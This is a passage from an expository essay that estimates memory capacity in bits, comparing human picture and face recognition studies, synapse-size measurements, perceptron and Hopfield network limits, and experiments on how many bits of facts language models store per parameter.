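A 10.2-bit code has fewer than 1,200 possible values. After 10,000 pictures, almost every code would already be in memory, almost every foil would seem familiar, and the students would have scored 50%. They scored 83%. With only five students in each group, the scores are uneven (the 4,000-picture group did slightly worse than the 10,000-picture group), but chance variation can't explain a gap that large. The code length restates the score and the number of pictures together and is not a fixed property of human memory.

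### The least a memory could store

Brady and colleagues describe Landauer's bits as memory addresses that are independent of content. Remembering 80% of 100 landscapes would give the same code length as remembering 80% of 100 colored letters, although a landscape contains far more to remember.

The codes don't give the minimum amount of storage either. Storing 2,500 codes of 13.8 bits each takes 34,500 bits. A memory could instead keep a checklist with one box for each of the 14,300 possible codes, and tick a box whenever a picture with that code appeared. The checklist leads to exactly the same choices but takes only 14,300 bits, or 5.7 bits a picture. It is smaller because it doesn't record which picture had which code, information that isn't needed for the test.

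The true minimum depends on how often the memory makes mistakes. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008) proves the minimum for fingerprints, which never miss an old item and mistake a fraction ε of new ones for old. In any one state, such a memory accepts about a fraction ε of all possible pictures as old, so the chance that it accepts all of n random pictures is about εⁿ. Every possible series of n pictures needs a state that accepts all of them, so the memory needs at least about 1/εⁿ states, which takes log₂(1/ε) bits per item.

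People also miss some old pictures, which lowers the requirement. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved the general result while studying why language models mistake false statements for facts. If a memory misses a fraction m of old items and accepts a fraction ε of new ones, and the old items are a tiny share of all possible items, the minimum number of bits per item is:

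(1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/ε) + m log₂(m/(1 − ε))

The adults missed 4% of repeated pictures and wrongly called 1.3% of new ones repeats. To do that well, they must have stored at least 5.8 bits per picture, or about 14,400 bits for 2,500 pictures. They missed about 20% of the repeats that came after 1,023 other pictures, which lowers the minimum for those to 4.3 bits per picture.

A forced choice needs even less information. Suppose a memory recognizes every old picture and also accepts 15% of new ones. The viewer then has to guess on 15% of pairs and gets half of those wrong, which gives the 92.5% score that Brady and colleagues observed. Such a memory needs at least log₂(1/0.15), or 2.7 bits per picture. Adding 4 bits for the details makes 6.7 bits per picture, or about 17,000 bits for the whole set. That is well under half the 44,500 bits that the random codes give for the same scores.

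The choice of method also matters for Landauer's lifetime estimate. Standing's students spent 5.6 seconds on each of the 10,000 pictures, including the gap before the next one. If they stored a 14.6-bit code for each picture, they stored 2.6 bits a second, close to Landauer's general rate of 2. But an 83% score requires only about 1.6 bits a picture, or 0.3 bits a second. The picture experiments therefore support a total of a billion bits only if people store several times more than the test requires.

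### Why the foils matter

People probably store more than the minimum number of bits. To reach the minimum, a memory has to turn pictures into codes unrelated to their content, so that two similar teacups are no easier to confuse than a teacup and a tractor. Human memory doesn't work that way. In *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*, Huebner and Gegenfurtner (2012) showed students 219 photographs for three quarters of a second each, then asked them to pick out the old pictures from new ones. A computer program measured how similar the photographs were in color and pattern. Students chose correctly 90% of the time when the new picture was unrelated to the old one, 89% when it had either the same subject or a similar look, and 79% when it had both.

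So people keep something of what a picture showed, and that takes more bits than an efficient fingerprint. It is hard to say how many more, because people could score highly against unrelated foils with very different amounts of memory. Another of Standing's experiments shows how little might be enough. Ten students saw 200 pictures and then had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. Their descriptions were typically about six words long, such as "Train crossing a trestle". To see how often a description would fit by luck, Standing had people compare the descriptions with 200 pictures that the students had never seen. They found that 13% of the descriptions were a good fit for at least one of the new pictures.

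A student who remembered only a six-word description of each of the 200 pictures would score 93.5%, because about 13% of foils would fit one of the descriptions and the student would guess wrong in half of those pairs. The real students scored 93.75%. Six words per picture could therefore account for their entire performance, although the pictures that nobody managed to describe may have been harder to summarize so distinctively.

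That score requires at least 3 bits per picture, and Landauer's code uses 10.5. A six-word description takes about 35 bits, at 1 bit per character of English. A student with a detailed mental image of every picture might store thousands of bits about each one and score no higher, because the foils were so different that the extra detail would rarely matter.

The results of Brady and colleagues rule out a memory that consists only of labels such as "teacup". Because the viewers couldn't predict which details would matter, they must have remembered several details about each object, though the test checked only one. Brady and colleagues warn against counting more bits for each new kind of foil, because the answers overlap. Someone who remembers that a door was open, for example, probably also remembers something about its angle, so adding up the bits from a thousand such questions would count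 the same memories many times.

Using only one object of each kind also made the task easier. Standing knew of only one clear case of very poor memory for pictures, in a study that used deliberately confusable items. Ordinary scenes are easier to tell apart. Huebner and Gegenfurtner describe an experiment in which people chose correctly between two scenes of the same kind 84% of the time, and their accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points each time the number of such scenes in the series doubled.

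People also do much worse when pictures mean nothing to them. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes an experiment in which people remembered objects much better from intact pictures than from lightly scrambled ones. Nickerson (1965) cites a study of meaningless black-and-white shapes in which people did little better than chance after only 15 other items. Someone who already knows what teacups look like can remember a new one by noting how it differs from the rest, but has to store a meaningless shape from scratch. The high scores for photographs thus depend on years of earlier learning, which none of the bit counts for pictures include.

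### Recognition and recall

The students who described pictures from memory also took a recognition test. After correcting for guesses, Standing estimated that they recognized 175 of the 200 pictures but could recall only about 52. Other groups saw words or nonsense syllables.

| Material (200 items) | Recognized | Recalled | Recognized per item recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 175 | 52 | 3.4 |
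| Printed words | 135 | 25 | 5.5 |
| Nonsense syllables | 49 | 11 | 4.3 |

The table shows that people also recalled twice as many pictures as words, which contradicts some psychologists' suspicion that pictures do well only because they suit recognition tests. Recall is harder for all three materials because the person must find the memory without seeing the item again. The 123 pictures that a typical student recognized but didn't recall had left some trace, so counting only what people recall would leave out much of what they have stored.

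Because people retell stories in their own words, *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) used language models to help analyze what they recalled. It also tested recognition by asking people whether particular clauses had been in the story. *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory* (2024) reports that as stories got longer, people summarized longer stretches in single sentences, so their retellings grew more slowly than the stories did. One sentence of a retelling might cover a single event or a whole chapter, so the number of sentences is a poor guide to the number of bits.

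### Faces

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, combined recall and recognition to count the faces people learn in everyday life. They gave 25 students an hour to list everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture or thought they would recognize, and another hour to list famous people. The average participant listed 362 acquaintances and 290 famous people and was still adding names when the time ran out. Jenkins and colleagues used the rate at which participants slowed down to estimate that the average participant would eventually have listed 549 acquaintances and 395 famous people.

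The participants then looked at two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures. A face counted as known only if they recognized both photographs. They recognized 4.62 faces in this set for every one they had listed from memory. Applying this ratio to everyone they could recall gave an average of 4,240 known faces, which Jenkins and colleagues rounded up to about 5,000. Individual totals ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000. The ratio comes from famous faces alone and could differ for friends and neighbors.

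Nobody has measured how many bits a person needs to store a familiar face. It must take more than a code for one photograph, because people recognize a face they know from new angles and in new light. But even at 1,000 bits each, 5,000 faces would take 5 million bits, or 0.5% of a billion bits.

*Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) describes a study by Bahrick and colleagues in which people who had left high school 50 years earlier could still pick out almost all of their classmates' yearbook photographs from those of strangers. The study covered gaps of up to 57 years by comparing people of different ages, which gave it less control over other differences between them, according to *Forgetting faces over a week*.

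Classmates see one another almost daily for years, so the result doesn't show that people would remember a picture for as long after seeing it for three seconds. People can forget even well-learned faces. *Forgetting faces over a week* also describes a test of people who had watched all six seasons of *Game of Thrones*. They recognized fewer characters as time passed, and did worse when a character's hair color was different.

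## How much could a network hold, judged by its connections?

Memory tests cover only part of what people know, so people may hold much more than their scores show. Counting the parts of a brain gives an upper limit on what those parts could hold, which may be far more than anyone remembers.

### Counting impulses and synapses

Von Neumann reached his figure of 10²⁰ bits by assuming that the brain has 10¹⁰ nerve cells and that each can register about 14 separate impressions a second, at one bit per impression. Over 60 years, or about 2 billion seconds, that makes 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. He also assumed that the brain never truly forgets anything, so its memory would have to hold all of those bits. He admitted that nobody knew what memory was physically made of or where in the nervous system it was.

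Merkle considers the figure almost certainly too high. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each would have to hold 2.8 million bits. The figure also counts the same information many times, because most nerve cells fire in response to other nerve cells. If a pinprick sets off a thousand cells, one after another, the calculation counts the pinprick a thousand times.

Estimates based on synapses depend on the number of synapses, which Merkle puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. More recent counts are hardly more precise. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects published figures of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. He multiplies the two and halves the result, because each synapse joins two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, a count from one of the more robust methods, this gives 4.3 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ synapses. A standard textbook gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole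 brain, while another of his sources gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex alone.

### From the size of a synapse to bits

The number of bits per synapse was largely guesswork until *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated it from anatomy. The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat brain measuring 6 × 6 × 5 thousandths of a millimeter. The block came from the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, and contained 449 synapses. Most of these were on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. Spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses, so head volume is a good guide to strength.

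To find out how precisely the brain sets these strengths, Bartol and colleagues compared synapses shaped by the same experience. Sometimes an axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output, forms two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have the same history of incoming signals and of activity in the receiving neuron. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the spine heads were nearly the same size. The coefficient of variation (a pair's standard deviation divided by its mean) was typically 0.083, compared with 0.39 when one axon formed synapses on two different dendrites.

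The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps, each wide enough that a spine would fall within its proper step 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With a variation of 0.083, each step has to be about 17% larger than the one below. The number of steps is therefore:

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Choosing one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

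Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the spines from the main block. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and grouped them into bins, using the median variation within pairs to set the bin width. This gave 24 bins. If all the sizes were equally common, a synapse could store log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits, but the entropy of the sizes they found was 4.1 bits. The new method is less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises its count from 24 to 25, while the old method's count rises from 26 to 39. But the bin width comes from only 10 pairs, and the standard error on the count of 24 is 5.4.

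Both methods probably overstate how much a synapse can reliably store. Samavat and colleagues set the bin width from the median pair, so about half of the pairs differ by too much to fit in one bin. Two synapses with the same history would fall into different bins at least half the time, which means the bins are too narrow to record that history reliably.

A rough correction uses log₂(R/r), the number of bits gained when a bell curve narrows from width R to width r. Synapses on different dendrites vary in size nearly five times as much as those in matched pairs. If sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a synapse's history determines a little over 2 bits of its size, and the rest is chance.

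At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 59 terabytes, close to the hardware capacity that Zheng and Meister calculated. At 2 bits each, they could hold about 25 terabytes. This difference is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty in the number of synapses. Bartol and colleagues give no total for the brain. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the psychologist Paul Reber cautions that researchers still don't know how the strength of synapses relates to processes as complex as memory.

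The total is a ceiling because a memory can't hold more bits than it takes to specify its state. If each of n synapses can have any of 26 strengths, there are 26ⁿ possible states, and specifying one takes 4.7n bits. Nobody tested what the rats had learned, so the calculation doesn't measure how much they remembered. It would give the same total even if most of the strengths recorded nothing the animals could use.

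It is also a ceiling only on what synapse strengths can store. Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a lower bound for each synapse, since more accurate measurements might reveal finer steps. The brain can also store information in where synapses grow. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives a formula by which a synapse that could form in any of 1,000 places would hold up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, more bits. Nowinski calculates that it takes 14 bytes, or 112 bits, to record which two neurons a synapse joins and which of their many contact points it uses. Few of those bits can record experience, though, because an axon can connect only to dendrites it passes close to.

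### Two labels per weight

Mathematicians can calculate the capacity of some artificial networks exactly. The simplest is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it isn't. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover proved that a large perceptron can store up to about 2 random yes-or-no labels per weight.

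His proof treats the inputs for each item as the coordinates of a point. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with yes on one side and no on the other. With two inputs, the boundary is a line that can rotate around the origin. In a full turn it crosses each point twice, and each crossing changes one label. So if no two points lie on the same line through the origin, P points can have 2P different sets of labels, out of 2ᴾ possible sets.

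| Points | Possible sets of labels | Sets that two weights can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |

For more inputs, Cover added the points one at a time. If the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the other labels, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label. Otherwise, the new point can have only one label. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, as if the perceptron had one weight fewer. If C(P, N) is the number of sets of labels that N weights can produce for P points, then:

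C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

A perceptron with N weights can therefore produce every set of labels for up to N points, and exactly half of the possible sets for 2N points. In a large perceptron, this share drops sharply around 2N points. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can produce about 99% of the possible sets for 1,900 points, half for 2,000, and 1.5% for 2,100.

A random label carries 1 bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. This is true even if the weights have unlimited digits, so using 32 bits for each weight doesn't allow the perceptron to store 32 bits of labels per weight. The perceptron also stores only the labels, and someone has to supply an item to get its label back.

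In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit by calculating what share of all possible weight settings gives the right labels. That share falls to zero at 2 labels per weight. Her method also works if each sum must clear zero by a margin, so that a small error in the inputs won't change the answer. With a margin of one standard deviation of the sum, the capacity falls to about 0.52 labels per weight.

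### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network with N units has a limit of about 0.138N fully recalled patterns under its usual learning rule. For each pattern, the rule raises the weight between two units by 1 if they have the same value and lowers it by 1 if they don't. When the network recalls one pattern, the contributions from all the others act as noise. At 0.138N patterns, the noise initially pushes about 0.4% of the units to the wrong value. With more patterns, these errors cause further errors until the pattern is lost.

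A network of 1,000 units can recall about 138 patterns, which contain 138,000 bits. It has 499,500 connections, so it stores 0.28 bits per connection. Each connection's weight is the sum of 138 steps up or down, one for each pattern, and specifying that sum takes about 4.6 bits, almost the same as the estimate for a rat's synapse. Writing down every weight separately would take 2.3 million bits, about 17 times as many as the patterns contain. The weights can't hold more information about the patterns than the patterns contain, so most of those bits are redundant. Counting the strengths of synapses could overstate a brain's memory in the same way.

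The learning rule is responsible for much of the low capacity. Each unit is a perceptron whose inputs are the other units, so by Gardner's calculation the best possible weights could store 2N patterns. The usual rule stores about 7% as many. However, Hopfield networks are meant to recover patterns from imperfect copies, and a network that held 2N patterns couldn't do this because it would have no margin for error.

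### From perceptrons to transformers

These limits don't apply directly to transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. Cover's proof depends on a flat boundary, but a network with many layers can form curved ones. In principle, a deep network can encode many labels in the digits of one very precise weight and use later layers to unpack them. A transformer also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, instead of answering yes or no. The 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers therefore doesn't contradict Cover's limit of 2.

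*Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network slightly closer to a transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by d numbers that define a direction in space. Each position in the sequence has its own d × d table of weights, and the output is another direction. Earlier theories of transformers assumed an unlimited d, took only one token as input or had no vocabulary.

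Bocchi and colleagues calculated how many random associations this network can store. If the output only has to point into the correct half of the space, the limit is again 2 associations per weight. If it has to come within 45 degrees of a target direction, the limit drops to about 2/d associations per weight, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is 1,000, that is one association for every 500 weights. But each association now contains about 500 bits, because a random direction would come that close to the target only about once in 2⁵⁰⁰ tries. The network therefore still stores about 1 bit per weight.

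Models of factual recall that use a single d × d table to link pairs of tokens show a similar pattern. Bocchi and colleagues report that the number of links they can store grows as d²/log d, slightly more slowly than the number of weights. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to d, the bits needed to specify each link grow as log d, so the bits stored per weight stay about the same. A Hopfield network does less well when its units hold directions instead of on-or-off values, because the number of patterns per unit falls as 1/d even though the number of weights grows as d².

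A network's capacity for random associations also doesn't limit how much it can predict when the data follows a rule. Bocchi and colleagues had one network, the teacher, label examples for another of the same design, the student. With more than d²/(d − 1) examples per position in the sequence, the student can match the teacher exactly. It then labels any number of further examples correctly without storing anything more.

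The token perceptron is still far simpler than a transformer. It has one layer and uses fixed weights for each position instead of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects a prediction. Bocchi and colleagues used a method from physics that is not mathematically rigorous, although simulations agreed with its results for storage. No theory yet gives the capacity of a full-sized language model, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

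### Why networks hold less than their connections allow

Merkle objects to estimates based on synapse counts because the brain is highly redundant, and many synapses may add nothing to its memory. The matched pairs in the rat hippocampus are an example. If two synapses have the same history and the same size, the second records almost nothing new. The main block contained 10 such pairs, or 20 of its 287 complete spines, and other spines may have had partners outside the block. A closer match is better evidence that the brain sets strengths precisely, but it also means that the two synapses duplicate more information.

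*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) develops a way to account for overlap between connections. It calculates how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups contain about the stored data. The method applies to networks that learn by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.

Noise makes the fine differences in strength hard to use. A synapse often fails to pass on a signal. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse responds to one signal in ten, the random failures take about 1,300 signals to average out to the precision they observed, or 22 minutes at one signal a second. A single signal therefore can't read out 4.7 bits, though a neuron can combine signals from many synapses. The strengths also change at random as the number of receptors in each synapse fluctuates. *Energetics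 of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* treats memory as needing a continuing supply of energy to counteract these changes.

Information is useful only if the network can retrieve it, so *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines storage as the mutual information between the original patterns and the ones the network retrieves, divided by the number of synapses. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, when each pattern activates only a few neurons, the settings that let a network retrieve the most patterns may leave its synapses underused.

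A brain also has to learn from experiences as they happen, without readjusting every synapse to suit all its earlier memories. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) analyzes networks shown each pattern only once and networks shown it many times. Their synapses have just two possible strengths, so each holds at most 1 bit. When synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories gradually overwrite old ones, but this doesn't always reduce capacity. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) found that up to a critical number of synapses per neuron, similar to the numbers in real brains, such networks store about as much as networks whose synapses have an unlimited number of strengths. The number of strengths may therefore matter much less than the figure of 4.7 bits suggests.

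If an adult remembers about a billion bits, the brain has roughly 100,000 synapses for each bit. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has so much more hardware than it needs for storage. Similarly, a library may keep one catalog by author and another by subject. The catalogs take up space without adding any books, but they let readers find a book when they remember only its author or its subject.

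Landauer's idea is plausible, but he didn't test it, and much of the brain does other work. Zheng and Meister think there are good explanations for the large number of neurons in what they call the outer brain, which handles the senses and movement. They know of no such explanation for the inner brain, which makes the much slower decisions that guide behavior. Flexible retrieval could be part of the reason the inner brain has so many neurons.

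## How many bits of factual knowledge does a model store per parameter?

Researchers first measured how much a language model knows by counting its correct answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses fact quizzes to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, credits Roberts and colleagues (2020) with showing that a model's size determines how much knowledge its parameters can hold. But a quiz score doesn't measure how much knowledge a model stores. On one test of world knowledge, a version of Meta's Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.9%, and one with 70 billion scored 63.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li question whether this means that ten times the parameters hold only 1.3 times the knowledge. The test may just cover facts that both models had many chances to learn.

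To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li invented the facts themselves, so they knew exactly how many bits there were to learn.

### The biographies

Each biography gives an invented person's name and six attributes. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. The attributes carry 46.6 bits, and a randomly chosen pronoun adds 1, for a total of 47.6 bits per person.

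Names carry information too, because the model has to store which of the 400 × 400 × 1,000, or 160 million, possible names are in use. In a dataset of a million people, one possible name in 160 is in use, so storing the names takes about log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per person. With the names included, the whole dataset contains about 55 million bits.

A program writes each biography by picking one of 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling the order of the sentences. A person can appear in training 1,000 times, almost never in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on this text, mostly using a slightly modernized version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the main datasets described between 10,000 and 10 million people.

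### From losses to stored bits

A model can predict most of the words in a biography of Anya Forger, such as "born" or "university", without storing any facts about her. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added up the loss only on names and attribute values. The loss on a value, measured in bits, is the value's codelength given the person's name.

Suppose a small dataset contains four people, each born in one of eight cities. Writing down one person's city without the model takes 3 bits, so all four people's cities take 12 bits. After training, the model gives each person's correct city a probability of one half. Each city now takes 1 bit to write down using the model, which saves 2 bits per person, or 8 bits in all.

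The parameters must hold at least those 8 bits, as a count of possible settings shows:

1. There are 8⁴, or 4,096, ways to assign cities to the four people.
2. The trained model gives the correct assignment a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.
3. With any one setting of the parameters, the probabilities of all 4,096 assignments add up to 1. That setting can give a probability of 1/16 to at most 16 of them.
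4. To do equally well whichever assignment is correct, the model needs at least 4,096/16, or 256, different settings. Telling 256 settings apart takes 8 bits.

For N people and T equally likely values, with the loss in bits, the same argument gives:

stored bits ≥ N × (log₂ T − average loss)

The formula counts partial knowledge. If a model has narrowed a person's employer from 263 companies to two but assigns those two equal probability, it has stored about 7 of the 8 bits.

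The calculation for names has to allow for the fact that even a perfect model can't predict whose biography will come next. If the four people's names come from a list of 64, a perfect model gives each of the four a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. Picking a name from the full list takes 6 bits, so the model has stored about 4 bits per name, or about 16 bits for all four. Adding the cities brings the total to about 24 bits. If the model had 12 parameters, it would be storing about 2 bits per parameter.

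Allen-Zhu and Li also made datasets in which the attribute values were random strings of characters. For these, they added a third term for the bits needed to store the list of possible values. They left that term out for the biographies, as if the model had the list of 300 universities from the start.

The bound is an average over randomly generated datasets. It can't apply to one fixed dataset, because a programmer could write that dataset into the model's code and the model would need no parameters to store it. The bound also gives only the minimum number of bits the parameters must hold, so to find the maximum, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on facts about more and more people until the number of stored bits stopped growing.

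### Two bits per parameter

After 1,000 exposures to the facts about each person, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When a dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. At that rate, storing a million biographies takes a model with about 30 million parameters.

The number of layers and their width had little effect on how much models stored per parameter, although models with a single layer stored slightly less. The kind of fact also made little difference. In the random-string datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000, and the best models still stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

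This figure happens to equal Cover's limit for a perceptron. But it is a measurement, not a proven maximum, so a better training method might exceed it. Morris and colleagues' figure for random text is higher.

The figure also depends on which parameters count. A model has parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and the biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the parameters for the unused tokens. By their count, the smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 88 million parameters instead of the usual 124 million, which raises its bits per parameter by about 40%. The difference is smaller for large models, where the vocabulary takes up a smaller share of the parameters.

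With only 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, so a fact can get many exposures in a single pass through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large collection of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times. Well-known facts can easily get 1,000 exposures, while the birthday of a minor official may get only a few.

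The table shows how other changes affected the best models. The figures for experts and junk text are approximate because they come from dividing 2 or 1 by the factors that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Condition | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| Parameters rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 | 2 |
| Parameters rounded to 4 bits | 1,000 | 0.7 |
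| 32 experts | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 32 experts | 100 | 0.7 |
| Seven eighths junk text | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven eighths junk text | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven eighths junk text | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Junk text, useful text labeled | 100 | 0.5 |
| Junk text, useful text labeled | 300 | 1 |

### Rounding, experts and other designs

Quantization means rounding a trained model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits lost almost no knowledge, so the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the 8-bit maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit parameter could still hold 2 bits, but the rounding destroyed much of the stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li used one rounding program, after training had finished, and suggest that rounding during training might lose less.

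A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the version that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, each layer had 32 small networks, called experts, and sent each token to one or two of them, so the model used about 9% of its parameters for any one token. It stored fewer bits per parameter than a model that uses all its parameters, but only by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 after 100. The drop would have been about tenfold if storage depended on the parameters in use, so a model can store facts in parameters that it rarely uses.

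Researchers often credit a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with storing its facts. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers, the remaining parameters still stored about 2 bits each after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too. After only 100 exposures, models with MLP layers stored more than 1.5 times as much per parameter as models without them. Llama and Mistral, two newer designs, matched GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to the newer designs' gated MLP layers, which are more complicated and harder to train.

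These differences almost vanish with more training, so they reflect how quickly a design learns. The same may be true of the differences Allen-Zhu found in a follow-up that tested more designs, again with 100 exposures. Linear models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, stored about 40% more than transformers when both had an added component that mixes information between neighboring tokens. Transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long as linear models could.

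In models close to full capacity, removing the last layer could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, so the facts don't seem to be divided neatly among the layers. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this way of storing knowledge to a safe with several combination locks.

### Junk text

Real training data contains a lot that is useless to a model, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people. Each of these people appeared less than once on average, too rarely for the model to learn much about them.

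With 100 exposures to each useful biography, adding junk cut the storage of useful facts from 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. The junk slowed the learning of everything else. It can't have filled the parameters, because the models stored almost none of it. More training made up much of the loss, but even after 1,000 exposures the models stored about 0.8 bits of useful facts per parameter, compared with 2 without junk.

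When the other seven eighths of the training text described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models stored as much about the people in the useful eighth as they would have without the repetitive text. So the slowdown in learning comes from a constant stream of new facts that are never repeated.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this loss of capacity simply by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. They didn't tell the models what the token meant. With the token, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and after 300 exposures the models stored 1 bit per parameter, as much as after 100 without junk. Presumably the token let training adjust the parameters for useful text with less interference from the junk.

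The experiment exaggerates in one way, since real web pages are not all random facts about strangers. Still, the figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to unusually clean training data. For a model trained on the open web, 2 bits is better treated as an upper estimate for facts of this kind.

### Facts or wording?

A model might complete the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on" correctly and still fail when asked for her birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this by freezing the model and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. The adapter hadn't been trained on those answers, so the facts had to come from the original parameters.

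The models answered questions nearly as accurately as they completed biographies. The gap was noticeable only in models at the limit of their capacity, where accuracy was lower by a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that the models stored the facts in a form they could use for other tasks, and not just as strings of words.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without varied wording, repeating one fixed biography per person 1,000 times. These models also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but the same researchers had earlier found that models trained this way can answer almost no questions about people left out of the fine-tuning data. Two models can therefore store the same number of bits even if only one can use the facts to answer questions.

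Varied wording takes up little of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 different biographies of each person, and the models trained on them still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. The small shortfall came from irrelevant details that Llama 2 had made up. Models trained on one fixed biography per person also stored slightly less than those trained on randomly assembled biographies, apparently because they used some capacity to memorize the sentences.

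*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) tested models with 35 million parameters, trained on facts about 15,000 invented people that appeared both in biographies and as separate questions and answers. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly but did worse at completing the biographies, and the paper concludes that the two formats compete for limited capacity. But if the paper's profiles contained about as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they totaled around a million bits, and a model of that size should have room for 70 million. It seems more likely that the models learned each fact separately in each format, and learned one format more slowly, than that they ran out of space.

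### Could 7 billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. In their 2024 preprint, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

The estimate starts from word counts. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. For textbooks, Allen-Zhu and Li looked up how many titles three large publishers list, rounded up to 100,000 books and assumed 160,000 words per book, which gives 16 billion words. They believe the total of 20.5 billion words contains fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than about 0.7 bits per word. They didn't measure this figure, and the whole claim depends on it.

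Storing the text word for word would take far more, about 100 billion bits at 1 bit per character and five characters a word. That is seven times what the model could hold. Much of it is wording, which doesn't count as knowledge here.

The invented biographies give a closer comparison. Anya Forger's is 54 words long and contains 47.6 bits, not counting her name, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain 18 billion bits, slightly too many for the claim to hold. Books repeat one another's facts, which would lower the total, but an encyclopedia may contain more facts per word than sentences written from templates. The claim could be right, but a modest change in the assumed density would make it wrong.

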